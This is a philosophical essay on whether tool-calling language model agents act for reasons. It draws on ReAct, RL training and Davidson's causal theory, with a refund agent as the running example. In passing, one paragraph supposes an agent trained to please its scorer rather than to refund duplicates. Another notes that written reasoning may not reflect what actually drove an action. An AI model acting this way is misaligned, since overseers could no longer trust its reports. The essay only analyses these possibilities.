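# Whether tool-calling language model agents act for reasons

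## What acting for a reason means, and how a tool-calling agent works

A tool-calling agent is a language model that runs in a loop with ordinary software. The model produces text that looks like reasoning, then a structured request to use a tool such as a search engine, a database or a payment system. Software outside the model carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the loop repeats until the task ends. Businesses use such agents to write programs, answer customers and move money.

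Someone who takes an umbrella because it is raining acts for a reason and can usually say what it was. A tool-calling agent also produces a statement that looks like a reason, and then does what that statement supports. Since the 1950s, philosophers of action have argued about what must be true of a person for "she took the umbrella because it was raining" to give her reason and not merely a cause of her behaviour. It is an open question whether anything similar is true of a tool-calling agent, or whether the agent only produces text and calls that have the form of reasoned action.

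Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle payment complaints. A customer writes that the shop charged her twice for order 4411, 40 euros each time. The agent writes "the second charge of 40 euros is a duplicate", looks up the order, calls `refund(4411, 40)` and reads "refund issued". If a human clerk had done the same, we would readily say that she refunded the money because the second charge was a duplicate. We may hesitate to say this of the agent. Engineers use "writes", "calls" and "reads" to mean only that text leaves or enters the model, so these verbs don't show whether the agent acted for a reason.

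### Sneezes, spiders and clerks

Not everything a person does is an action in the sense that matters here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* lists coughing, sneezing, blinking and blushing as things people do in some minimal sense while remaining passive. A sneeze has causes, but it makes no sense to ask the sneezer what he was hoping to achieve.

Some behaviour has a purpose without having a reason behind it. Harry Frankfurt, an American philosopher, illustrated this in 1978 with a spider. When a spider walks across a table, it controls its own legs, and the movements serve to get it from one place to another, so their purpose can explain them. Yet nobody supposes that spiders deliberate. The lecture notes *Mind and Reality* set out the argument Frankfurt built on this case. There is a difference between what a spider does and what merely happens to it, and the same difference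 applies to humans. Spiders have no intentions, so intention cannot explain the difference for them. Because the difference is the same for humans, intention cannot explain it for them either.

That argument depends mostly on the word "same", and a defender of intention can reply that human life contains a further contrast that spiders lack. But even someone who rejects the conclusion has to grant that the spider behaves purposively without acting for reasons. People do this too, for example when they drop a sweet wrapper while thinking of something else.

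Much human action, including the clerk's, involves more than that. The person has adopted her goal after considering her options, and she is aware of what she is doing and what she is doing it for.

Unlike a sneeze, the shop agent's behaviour depends on the complaint and tends to end it. If the record showed a single charge, a competent agent would usually write to the customer and not issue a refund. This makes its behaviour purposive in a fairly thin sense, though the refund may have a point only for the shop, whereas the spider's steps have a point for the spider. Calling the system an "agent" doesn't show that it acts intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes that, in a very broad sense, anything that brings about a change in something else acts on it, so agents are nearly everywhere. The dispute is about the narrower sense, which ties agency to intentional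 action.

### Reasons why, and reasons for which

The question looks easier than it is because the word "reason" is ambiguous. *Do Robots Act for Reasons?* (Sandis, 2021) distinguishes the reasons why someone acted from the reasons for which they acted. Suppose someone oversleeps and misses a lecture. Oversleeping is a reason why they missed it, but not a reason for which they missed it, because they did not treat it as a point in favour of staying away. If they go to the doctor because they keep oversleeping, the oversleeping is a consideration they act on.

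There are always reasons why a machine behaves as it does. Sandis divides them into structuring causes, which lie in how people programmed the machine, and triggering causes, which lie in its surroundings. The structuring causes of the refund include the model's training and the shop's instructions, and the triggering cause is the customer's message. A complete list of these causes would explain the refund but not settle whether the agent acted in light of anything it took to favour paying. Sandis thinks the answer matters because people are about to hand machines important decisions, and those decisions should have reasons behind them.

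A *motivating reason* is a consideration that an agent acts on, whether or not it is a good one. A *normative reason* is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who brings in a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce obesity in children is a normative reason for it, and may also be her motivating reason. A corrupt minister might bring in the same tax because her husband sells low-sugar drinks. Good reasons support her action, but she does not act for those reasons.

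Othello has a motivating reason without a normative one. He kills Desdemona because, as he thinks, she has been unfaithful. She has not, and it is hard to see how infidelity could favour murder in any case. His case also shows a third use of the word "reason", for what explains an action. The fact that Othello *believes* Desdemona unfaithful explains the killing, but his motivating reason is her supposed infidelity. He is thinking about her, not about his own state of mind, just as people normally reason about the world and only occasionally about their beliefs.

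If the second charge in the shop example was in fact for a second pair of shoes, the refund was a mistake, because there was no duplicate charge to favour it. The agent may still have had a motivating reason, just as Othello did despite his error. If the charge was a duplicate, but the agent pays out whenever a customer sounds angry enough, the refund is correct only by luck. Scoring agents by how often they do the right thing, as most tests of agents do, therefore cannot settle whether they act for reasons.

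Normative reasons can also conflict. The charge is a duplicate, which favours the refund, but the customer's bank has already reversed the payment, which is a stronger reason against it. A clerk who deliberates well takes account of both.

Most accounts of acting for a reason also require the agent to stand in some epistemic relation to the consideration. On one view, the agent must at least believe it. Others require knowledge when the consideration is a fact, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of the kind they use: someone glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time, five o'clock, and leaves for an appointment. He is on time, but the fact that it was five o'clock did not guide him. Similarly, when the shop's agent writes that the second charge is a duplicate, it has only the customer's word for it. If it paid the refund at once and turned out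 to be right, a defender of the knowledge view might say that the fact of the duplicate had not guided the refund. Looking up the record before paying could give the agent something better than a guess, provided that it would have acted differently on seeing a different record.

Many philosophers add that the agent must see the consideration as favouring what it does. Donald Davidson held that from the agent's point of view there must have been "something to be said for the action". Warren Quinn imagined a man with a bare disposition to turn on radios, who sees nothing good in turning them on. He does it regularly, but does not seem to do it for a reason. Kieran Setiya disputes the condition, arguing that an account of acting for reasons can do without it, and others object that animals and small children may act for reasons before they can think of anything as good. What a machine would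 need in order to act for reasons depends heavily on this dispute. If acting for a reason requires believing that some fact is a reason, the agent needs something like the concept of a reason. If the consideration only has to guide the action in the right way, a simpler creature could qualify, and perhaps a simpler machine could too.

### One event under several descriptions

In Davidson's best-known example, a man comes home and flips a switch, which turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without his knowing it, alerts a burglar. Davidson and Elizabeth Anscombe held that this is one action with several descriptions, intentional under "turning on the light" and unintentional under "alerting the burglar". On their view, an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. Alvin Goldman and others hold that turning on the light *generates* a separate act of alerting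 the burglar, which is an action because of the act that generated it. Both sides agree that what someone does unintentionally depends on something they do intentionally.

The refund can also be described in many ways. It is outputting a short string of characters, calling a function, and returning a duplicate payment. Perhaps it is also pushing the shop over its daily refund limit and setting off an alarm in the accounts department. If the agent acts at all, the refund must be intentional under one of these descriptions, and the natural candidate is "returning a duplicate payment".

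An event that has a mechanical description can also be intentional under another description. When someone raises an arm, muscles contract and nerves fire, and most people know nothing about the firing, but the person can still be raising the arm intentionally. Likewise, the lowest description on the list, that the agent puts out characters, does not settle whether the agent is also doing something intentionally.

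Anscombe and the early Davidson thought that acting intentionally is the same as acting for a reason. Most later philosophers closely tie intention to reasons without making them identical, and a minority hold that an agent can start an action spontaneously, for no reason. Anscombe and Davidson took their pattern for reasons for acting, the practical syllogism, from Aristotle. Its major premise gives a goal, and its minor premise gives the agent's view of how to reach it. The shop's case fits this pattern. The major premise is that duplicate payments are to go back to the customer, the minor premise is that the second charge on order 4411 is a duplicate, and the conclusion is to refund it. This fit proves little on its own, because anyone can also write a syllogism that fits the spider.

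### From tokens to a refund

A language model works on *tokens*, which are chunks of text a few characters long: a short word, a piece of a longer one, a few digits, a bracket. Its vocabulary usually runs to tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next one:

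$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. A program then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. A model produces all its text this way.

Suppose that only two continuations are possible. One begins a refund and has a score of 3, and the other begins a request for a receipt and has a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the refund has a probability of about 88 per cent, and at a temperature of 0.5, about 98 per cent. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the continuation with the top score, which engineers call greedy decoding. At temperatures above zero, an agent given the same record may refund the money in most runs and ask for a receipt in a few. This randomness does not rule out acting for reasons, because the probabilities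 may still depend on the right things, but it makes a single run poor evidence of what an agent tends to do.

The network's *context* is the sequence of tokens it works from, and its *context window* is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. The network's weights, the numbers set in training, ordinarily stay the same while the agent works. The weights hold the agent's general knowledge about shops and refunds, but any information it has about order 4411 in particular must be in the context.

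Before the customer's message arrives, the *scaffold*, the ordinary software around the model, places the shop's instructions and a description of each tool in the context. The description of the refund tool might give its name, `refund`, a sentence on what it does, and its two inputs, an order number and an amount in euros. The network processes this description like any other text. Training has made the model likely to respond to such descriptions with calls in a fixed format, between markers that separate a call from ordinary prose.

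When a call appears in the output, the scaffold stops the model and parses the text. It checks that the tool exists and that the inputs are of the right type, and a careful shop also has it check that the amount is within some limit. Then the scaffold runs the function. The payment system moves 40 euros and returns a result, which the scaffold turns into text and adds to the context before running the model again. If the call is missing a bracket, the scaffold returns an error message, and the model usually produces a corrected call. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer without a call, or when the scaffold reaches a limit on the number of steps.

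| Text that enters the context | Where it comes from | What happens outside |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tool descriptions | The shop, through the scaffold | Nothing |
| The customer's complaint about order 4411 | The customer | Nothing |
| "the second charge of 40 euros is a duplicate" | The model | Nothing |
| A call to look up order 4411 | The model | The scaffold queries the order database |
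| A record with two charges of 40 euros | The database, through the scaffold | Nothing |
| `refund(4411, 40)` | The model | The payment system returns 40 euros |
| "refund issued" | The payment system, through the scaffold | Nothing |

The model moves the money only indirectly, through the scaffold that carries out its call. Philosophers distinguish what a person does directly from what follows from it. Someone who uses her good right arm to push her paralysed left arm directly moves only her right arm. The left arm's movement is an effect, as the light coming on is an effect of flipping a switch, but she has still moved her left arm. Likewise, working through a scaffold no more prevents an agent from acting than working through a switch prevents a person from turning on a light. Any difficulty about the agent's reasons lies in how the call came about.

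On that point the mechanism gives one firm result. The probability of the whole call is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and each of those depends on everything earlier in the context:

$$p(\text{call} \mid c) = \prod_k p(x_k \mid c, x_1, \ldots, x_{k-1})$$

The context $c$ includes the sentence about the duplicate, so that sentence is part of the input from which the network computes the refund call. This doesn't show how much the sentence affects the call. The network might compute the same call from the complaint and the order record alone.

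### Thoughts as a kind of action

The loop took its standard form from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), whose title shortens "reasoning" and "acting". Earlier work had used models either to reason in text or to choose actions, but rarely both. *ReAct* had models alternate between the two.

The formal version starts from an ordinary account of a decision-maker. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and takes an action $a_t$ from a set $A$ of available actions. Its context is the history so far, $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, and its *policy* $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$ gives the probability of each action in that context. Yao and colleagues then enlarge the set of actions:

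$$\hat{A} = A \cup L$$

$L$, the space of language, is all the text the model could write. An action $\hat{a}_t$ from $L$ is a *thought*. It has no effect on the environment and returns no observation, but it joins the context, so $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, and everything later depends on this longer context. In the shop example, the sentence about the duplicate is in $L$, and the lookup and the refund are in $A$.

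Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ReAcTree*, restate the policy in a way that shows what else goes into it:

$$a_t \sim p_{\text{LLM}}(\,\cdot \mid P, g, c_t)$$

The language model samples the action from its distribution, given an initial prompt $P$, a goal $g$ in plain words and the context. After a thought, the next observation is empty. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), which is about industrial 3D printing, still describes the loop as thought, tool call and observation.

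Calling a thought an action is technically convenient because it lets one policy cover everything the model outputs. It also matters for whether the agent acts for reasons, because in this formalism the same process produces a thought and a refund, and the two differ only in what happens afterwards. The thought comes before the refund and remains in the context, but the mathematics does not make it the *ground* of the refund.

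### What ReAct achieved in 2022

Yao and colleagues tried the method on four tasks. HotpotQA is a set of questions that need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. In Fever, the model has to judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it, or gives too little information to decide. For both, the model had three tools: one to search for a page, one to find the next sentence containing a given string, and one to submit an answer. ALFWorld is a text game in which the player does household chores, such as examining a sheet of paper under a desk lamp, in homes that can have more than 50 locations. WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products, where the agent has to buy one that fits a customer's instructions.

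The model was PaLM-540B, a large Google model, and the researchers did not change its weights. They guided it with worked examples in its context: six for HotpotQA, three for Fever, two for each ALFWorld prompt and one for WebShop. Each example recorded a human's thoughts and actions on a similar task, along with the resulting observations. For comparison, they also used versions of the same examples with the thoughts removed and, on the two Wikipedia tasks, versions with only the thoughts.

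| Task (score in per cent) | Thoughts and actions | Actions only | Thoughts only | Specially trained system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, exact answers | 27.4 | 25.7 | 29.4 | 67.5 |
| Fever, correct verdicts | 60.9 | 58.9 | 56.3 | 89.5 |
| ALFWorld, games won (best prompt) | 71 | 45 | – | 37 |
| WebShop, fully correct purchases | 40.0 | 30.1 | – | 29.1 |

ReAct's gains on the Wikipedia tasks were small, and on HotpotQA it did slightly worse than reasoning without tools. The best results on these tasks came from combining ReAct with a majority vote over 21 samples of plain reasoning, which scored 35.1 on HotpotQA and 64.6 on Fever. ReAct became known for its results on the household game and WebShop, though its WebShop score was well below expert humans' 59.6.

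The researchers also read 200 of the HotpotQA runs by hand. They attributed 56 per cent of plain reasoning's failures to invented facts, and none of ReAct's. Faulty reasoning accounted for 47 per cent of ReAct's failures, against 16 per cent for plain reasoning. The model frequently repeated the same thought and action, which Yao and colleagues suspected was due to greedy decoding. Whatever the cause, an agent that repeats a search that has just returned nothing is not responding to that result, and this looks more like a stuck mechanism than acting for a bad reason.

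The researchers believed these results showed that the thoughts guided the actions. They recommended the method partly because a person can inspect the thoughts "to understand the decision basis of model actions", and can edit a thought to correct what the agent does next. They also tested a variant in which the thoughts could only restate the situation and what remained to be done, without the looser planning and common sense. The best score on ALFWorld dropped from 71 to 53, which suggests that the content of the thoughts affected how well the agent performed.

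*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes this. Its experiments altered the worked examples, and even replacing words with synonyms was enough to disrupt performance. The paper attributes the success in tasks like ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the examples and the task, not to the interleaving of thoughts with actions or the particular content of the thoughts. The 2022 comparisons cannot rule this out. Removing the thoughts from a prompt changes the examples as well as the run, so prompts with thoughts may score better because their examples are richer, not because the agent's own thoughts helped during the run. If the paper is right, the early agents are weak candidates for acting on the reasons they wrote down.

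The way people made the examples also calls for caution. Annotators typed their thoughts alongside the actions they had taken. A model that continues this pattern will produce reason-like sentences before its actions because the people in the examples did. That explains why "the second charge is a duplicate" has the form of a reason, whether or not the sentence affects the refund.

Researchers still use plain ReAct as a baseline. In tests by Choi and colleagues on household tasks that span several rooms, it reached the goal 26 per cent of the time with Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from 2024. Adding a simple table of where the agent had seen things, which the scaffold kept outside the model, raised this to 31 per cent. Using the table and also splitting the job among a tree of smaller agents raised it to 61 per cent. So part of what one might call the agent's memory can be outside the network,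 and a search for its reasons may have to include the whole loop.

### From worked examples to reinforcement

The agents of 2025 and 2026 run in much the same loop, but developers now train large models to reason and use tools by *reinforcement learning*, a method that adjusts a network according to how well its attempts turn out. Yao and colleagues left this for future work. They did train smaller models on 3,000 successful ReAct runs, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained in this way beat every prompting method on a 62-billion-parameter one. Reinforcement learning for tool use already existed, but it did not look clearly better than prompting. On WebShop, a smaller system trained on human demonstrations and then by reinforcement on more than 10,000 instructions succeeded 28.7 per cent of the time, less often than PaLM with a single example in its prompt.

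In the newer method the developer sets a task whose outcome a program or another model can check. For a shop agent, the check might be whether the right customer ends up with the right amount. The model attempts the task many times, thoughts and calls included, and each run $\tau$ receives a score $R(\tau)$. In its simplest form the training moves the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R(\tau) - b\big)\sum_k \nabla \log p(x_k \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{k-1})\Big]$$

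where $b$ is a baseline such as the average score, and the sum runs over the tokens that the model itself produced, leaving out the text that came back from tools. Runs that score above the baseline become more likely and runs below it less likely. In practice developers use more elaborate versions, and they still begin with a model that has learned from vast amounts of human writing and often from demonstrations too.

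Training agents to use tools weakens the sceptical explanation of 2022. A trained agent can work from an unfamiliar tool description with no worked examples in its context, so resemblance to examples in the prompt cannot explain its behaviour. Its thoughts are also no longer just a continuation of an annotator's notes. Training selects for runs that end well, so one would expect some of the thoughts to persist because they improve the tool calls that follow.

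But the score is for the whole run. If the right customer receives her 40 euros, training makes the agent more likely both to write the sentence about the duplicate and to issue the refund, whether the sentence led to the refund, helped the computation in some way unrelated to its meaning, or had no effect. Rewarding outcomes therefore selects thoughts that are useful, or at least harmless, without directly selecting for accurate accounts of why the agent acted.

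The main philosophical accounts of acting for a reason offer three tests for such an agent. Davidson held that the reason must cause the action, so the first test is whether the consideration the agent writes down, or some internal state with the same content, causes the refund in the right way. Michael Bratman understood intention as commitment to a plan, so the second test is whether an agent that has decided on the refund keeps to that decision through the later steps and reconsiders only when something relevant changes. Anscombe held that people know what they are doing and why without observing themselves, so the third test is whether the agent knows this about the refund without having to read its own transcript.

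## Davidson's requirement that the reason be the cause

In the early 1960s many philosophers held that reasons could not be causes. They thought that giving someone's reason made the action intelligible, rather than explaining what caused it. On this view even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" does not name a cause of the kneeling. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute, gives Davidson most of the credit for overturning that view with his article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). Most philosophers of action now accept that reasons are causes. This idea is a natural place to start with a machine, since nobody doubts that a machine's outputs have causes.

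### The primary reason

For Davidson, a reason for acting consists of a pro-attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this particular action is of that kind. He called the pair a *primary reason*, and held that someone acts intentionally only if such a pair causes the action. Ferrero explains in *Intention* that a pro-attitude can be anything from an urge to a sense of duty, so the clerk in the shop needs no warm feelings about her customer. If she thinks she ought to return duplicate payments, and believes that sending back 40 euros on order 4411 would return one, she has a primary reason for the refund. Her belief also determines the descriptions under which the refund is intentional, which include "returning a duplicate payment" but not "setting off an alarm in accounts".

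A primary reason is a pair of mental states, whereas the clerk's motivating reason, that the second charge is a duplicate, is about an order. Pamela Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, argues that philosophers have confused themselves by calling both "reasons for action". For Davidson, the two are connected because anyone who knows what the clerk believes and favours can work out what appealed to her about the refund.

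Davidson's main argument is that a person can have a reason to do something, do it, and still not do it for that reason. Suppose the clerk thinks duplicate charges should be refunded and believes this charge is a duplicate. She also wants the customer to stop shouting and believes a refund would achieve that. Either pair of attitudes would make the refund reasonable from her point of view. Yet she may have given the refund only to stop the shouting. On his account, this is because the wish for quiet caused the refund and her views about duplicates did not. His opponents said that a reason explains an action by placing it in a context or pattern, but both pairs do that equally well here.

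Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, observes that this argument rests on the lack of any real alternative to a causal reading of "because". This doesn't prove the causal reading, but it leaves opponents to supply an alternative. The argument also counts against crediting the shop's agent with a reason just because that reason fits what it did. The agent's context contains an angry complaint, an instruction to refund duplicate charges and a record with two charges. An observer can construct several primary reasons from these that fit the refund, but their fit doesn't show which of them, if any, caused the call.

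Critics objected that causes and effects must be separate events, while a reason and the action it explains are connected in meaning. Davidson replied that the connection is between descriptions of the events. One can describe a patient's pain as "the pain that the drilling caused" without making the pain and the drilling a single event. He also conceded that beliefs and pro-attitudes, being lasting states, are not strictly causes. The clerk may have favoured refunding duplicate charges for years, but the refund is caused by an event, such as her coming to believe, when she sees the second line of the record, that this charge is a duplicate.

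### From having a reason to settling on an action

At first Davidson denied that intentions were separate states of mind. On his view, saying that the clerk paid "with the intention of" returning a duplicate meant only that the right primary reason had caused the payment. This view left out what happens when reasons conflict, and made it hard to see how anyone could intentionally act against their own better judgement.

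In 1969 he therefore divided practical reasoning into stages. The clerk judges that the refund is desirable in so far as the charge is a duplicate, and undesirable in so far as the bank has already reversed it. She weighs these considerations and judges that, all things considered, she should not pay. That judgement is conditional on what she has weighed, and Davidson thought that action follows only from an unconditional, or *all-out*, judgement. A weak-willed clerk reaches the same conditional judgement, but goes straight from "a refund would end this phone call" to an all-out judgement in favour of paying.

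In *Intending*, Davidson (1978) considered a man who intends to build a squirrel house but never acts on the intention. There is no action for his primary reason to cause, so the intention must exist apart from any action. Davidson now identified intentions with all-out judgements. The primary reason contributes to the judgement, which leads to the action.

Written reasoning often contains sentences that resemble each of these stages, from "this looks like a duplicate" to "I will issue the refund now". But suppose an agent writes that it should wait for the bank and then issues the refund anyway. This could be weakness of will, or the sentence about waiting may have had no effect on the computation that led to the refund. On Davidson's theory, it is weakness of will only if there was an all-out judgement in favour of the refund, and the text doesn't contain one. Random sampling adds another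 difficulty, because if the network gives the refund a probability of 88 per cent and a request for a receipt 12 per cent, an ordinary program that doesn't respond to reasons picks between them at random.

### The climber's nerves

Davidson himself raised the best-known problem for his theory. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens. They would make letting go reasonable, and they cause it, but he never chose to let go and did not do so intentionally.

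Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. Because of such cases, a primary reason has to cause the action "in the right way". Speaks points out that the 1963 article gave only necessary conditions for acting intentionally, and that this phrase is supposed to make them sufficient. Davidson suggested that the right way might run through a course of practical reasoning, but wrote that he despaired of spelling it out.

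Davidson later explained that to identify the right kind of causal process, one would have to say how people reach decisions when their evidence and desires conflict. He thought nobody could do this without notions such as "good reason for believing". A definition of acting for a reason would then rely on notions closely related to the one it was meant to explain. Ferrero argues that Davidson could accept this, since he never expected the laws of physical causation to capture what makes an action rational. Many other causalists cannot, because they hoped to show how acting for a reason is built from ordinary causes.

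One repair distinguishes basic actions, which a person just does, from actions a person does by doing something else. In a basic action, such as opening one's hand, the attitudes must guide the movement while it happens. The climber's attitudes don't do this, because his nerves only jolt his hands. In other actions, the result must come about roughly as planned. A refund could fail this second condition. Suppose the agent outputs a call with a missing bracket, and the faulty text happens to trigger a bug that pays the customer 40 euros. She has her money, but the agent has not refunded it intentionally.

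Michael Smith's *The explanatory role of being rational* (2009) begins with the standard formula, on which an action is a bodily movement suitably caused by a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Smith proposes that the agent's rational capacities must also help produce the movement. What would happen in other circumstances partly shows whether a capacity is at work. If the climber had believed that gripping harder would free him of the weight, he would have gripped harder had he been exercising his capacity to fit means to ends, but because he was unnerved, his hands would have loosened anyway. This deals well with the climber, but Smith's defenders still have to explain the difference between exercising a capacity and merely having it while something else produces the movement. Saying that the capacity must operate in the right way brings back the original problem.

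Still, the proposal suggests a test that engineers can run. Suppose the shop's agent issues the refund in 95 per cent of runs after writing that the second charge is a duplicate, but in only 40 per cent when an engineer deletes that sentence. The sentence clearly has an effect. Now suppose the engineer edits it to say that the charge is *not* a duplicate, and the agent still issues the refund in 93 per cent of runs. The word "duplicate" is then probably making a refund more likely by association, whatever the sentence says about the charge. That would be a deviant causal chain much like the climber's. These figures are invented, but researchers have edited the written reasoning of real models in much this way.

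### Where the refund's primary reason might be

The obvious places to look for the primary reason behind `refund(4411, 40)` are the sentence the agent wrote, the network's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes each token), and the training that set the network's weights.

The written sentence is the easiest to inspect, but it is not in itself a belief, just as a note on the clerk's desk is not. To count as the belief half of a primary reason, it would have to affect the call through its content about the charge. It should also play the other roles of a belief, so the agent's email to the customer should agree with it, and a record showing only one charge should lead the agent to withdraw it. The sentence also contains no pro-attitude. The shop's instruction to return duplicate payments is in the same context and might supply one, but the instruction states what the shop wants,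 and something would have to make the agent favour it too.

Activations are better candidates for the cause, because the context can affect the call only through them. For them to contain the belief that the charge is a duplicate, some pattern would have to track whether it is one across differently worded complaints and records, and changing that pattern would have to change the call accordingly. If the pattern tracked only how angry the customer sounded, the refund might still be intentional under the description "placating a customer", but not under "returning a duplicate payment". It is harder to say what would count as the pro-attitude, because a pattern that merely precedes refunds could be an early stage of producing the call. Better evidence would be that the pattern also leads to other means to the same end, such as a request for a manager's approval when the refund tool is switched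 off.

Training history explains much about the refund, but it can't be a primary reason. The clerk's upbringing may likewise explain why she is honest, but it isn't a belief or pro-attitude that she has when she pays. At most, training could have left the network with a lasting disposition that serves as the pro-attitude. That disposition would have to favour returning duplicates, but it might instead favour whatever satisfied the program that scored the training runs. The agent would then be like the corrupt minister with her sugar tax, doing the right thing but not for the reason that supports it.

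The most plausible primary reason therefore combines parts of all three. Training and the shop's instructions would give the agent a standing disposition to refund duplicate charges, and the order record would produce an internal state that represents this charge as a duplicate. The written sentence would sometimes help produce that state. This matches Davidson's distinction between lasting attitudes and the event that triggers them.

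Even a system that met these conditions might fall short of acting for reasons as people do. Ferrero notes that Davidson's early account may fit merely purposive behaviour better than full human action, since it requires only motivation by a belief and a pro-attitude. If so, the account is too easy to satisfy, and some animals that never deliberate might satisfy it too.

### Settling the question

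Hieronymi leaves open whether anyone can specify the right causal chain, and draws a different lesson from the climber. The climber's want and belief contain considerations in favour of letting go, but nothing in the story shows that *he* treated those considerations as reasons. The case bears out the philosopher Thomas Nagel's earlier complaint that, if desires and beliefs merely cause what people do, people don't really act for reasons at all.

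She proposes instead that a reason is a consideration that bears on a question, or that someone takes to bear on one. Suppose Erin leaves a room because she thinks the meeting is over. She takes the meeting's being over to settle the question of whether to leave. In settling that question she intends to leave, and she then carries out the intention. The complex fact that she did all this explains her departure. It remains a fact even if the meeting was still going on, so the explanation never has to cite a falsehood.

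Hieronymi's account rules out deviant causal chains, because the climber never settled the question of whether to let go. It also meets Davidson's demand, because it specifies which considerations Erin actually acted on, without insisting that the explanation is causal. But Hieronymi acknowledges that she leaves much unexplained, including what it is to "take" a consideration to settle a question and how an intention leads to a movement. She compares her account to saying that Erin won a match by scoring more points than her opponent. A spectator would learn very little from that, but a detailed explanation that left out how she scored the points would have missed her winning.

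This form of explanation does not exclude machines, since Hieronymi allows that some set of mechanisms might amount to an agent's settling a question. But an engineer who traced every step from the order record to the refund call would still have to show that these steps amount to the agent's settling whether to pay. It is not enough that the agent writes "Should I refund this? Yes", because a program could print those words before every payment without settling anything.

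### Taking something as a reason

Hieronymi requires the agent to treat something as a reason, which is close to the view that an agent must see a consideration as favouring what it does. In 2014, Paul Boghossian called a similar requirement on inference the *taking condition*. Under this condition, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that.

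The condition threatens a regress if "taking" means believing. Suppose the clerk believes that the charge is a duplicate. To act on this, she must also believe that its being a duplicate is a reason to refund it. But she might hold both beliefs without refunding the charge on the basis of them. If she needs a third belief, that the first two together are a reason to refund, the same problem arises for all three. Lewis Carroll made this point about logic in an 1895 dialogue in which a tortoise accepts every premise Achilles offers, including that the earlier premises prove the conclusion, and still declines to draw the conclusion.

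The same regress arises in the text of an agent loop. An engineer might prompt the agent to write "a duplicate charge is a reason for a refund" before it pays. This adds a sentence to the context, but the network still has to produce the call from the longer context, however many such sentences are added. In both people and machines, something must lead from considerations to action without first becoming another premise.

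Hieronymi avoids the regress by denying that taking is a belief. To take a consideration to settle a question is to *treat* it as a conclusive reason, without necessarily believing that it is one. She is probably right, but her view makes the condition less useful for arguing that machines don't act for reasons. If treating a fact as a reason depends on how one gets from the fact to the action, a network might do it without having the concept of a reason. The critic then needs to say what a network lacks when it weighs the duplicate against the bank's reversal and pays only if, on balance, they favour paying.

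Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder used a related regress argument in "Deliberation and Acting for Reasons" (2012). People often deliberate for reasons, for example because a decision is important and there is time to think. If acting for a reason required deliberating first, they would have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and so on forever. So people can do at least some things for reasons without deliberating about them, such as replying quickly in conversation. On Arpaly and Schroeder's view, deliberation helps people respond to their reasons, but it isn't what makes an action a response to reasons.

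If the regress argument is right, an agent can act for a reason without writing a thought first. The argument applies closely to *ReAct*, which classes thoughts as a kind of action. Writing "the second charge is a duplicate" can't be what makes an agent's outputs reasoned actions, because the sentence is itself an output, and we can ask for what reason, if any, the agent produced it. So an agent that writes no thoughts, as in the runs with actions only, may still act for reasons, though we have one less kind of evidence about what they are. A defender of deliberation can reply that people's quick actions count as reasoned only because people are able to deliberate. The regress argument doesn't refute this reply, since it shows only that deliberation need not come before every action.

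### What Davidson required of a thinker

It is still an open question whether the agent has any beliefs or pro-attitudes that could make up a primary reason. Davidson set demanding conditions for having them, requiring language, a wide network of other attitudes, and a history. Neither a thing's origin nor its material mattered to him in itself. In a 1990 essay reprinted in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), he allowed that people might as well be made of silicon, or reconstituted orange juice, if those could work as their actual materials do.

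Davidson's argument that belief requires language comes from "Rational Animals" (1982). He held that to have a belief, one must grasp that beliefs can be false. Someone who thinks there is a coin in his pocket and finds the pocket empty is surprised, and surprise involves a contrast between what he believed and what is so. Davidson thought that creatures acquire this contrast only by communicating. *triangulating on thought and norms* describes the basic case, in which two people respond to the same object and to each other's responses to it, and so fix what they are talking about. Adina Roskies, in *Davidson's Master Argument*, objects that nothing in this picture requires a full-blown concept of belief. Her objection supports the case for belief in animals more than in language models, because models already produce sentences that draw the contrast, such as "I assumed the refund had gone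 through, but it failed", though this doesn't settle whether they grasp it.

The computers of 1990 fell far short of the wide network of attitudes that Davidson required. He denied that a chess program plays chess, because playing requires wanting to win, which requires understanding what winning is in general and having other desires. A computer that gives the departure time of a flight from Turin does not know when the flight leaves, since it doesn't know what a flight is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. He thought that someone could in principle add what was missing. Language models today easily answer questions about flights, Turin and Tuesdays, so they are much harder to dismiss as too narrow, even if giving the right answers falls short of knowing.

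His requirement of a history is harder to meet. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Davidson objected that the interrogator sees too little. The computer's sentences may be perfect English, but a programmer may have supplied every connection between the words and the world. Letting the interrogator watch the machine among objects would help, but it wouldn't be enough. A machine with sensors might produce "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range and still mean nothing by it, because it has learned nothing from dogs. Davidson compared it to a person who has only ever met "cogs", creatures that look exactly like dogs but aren't. When this person calls a dog a "dog", he is mistaken, because his word means cog.

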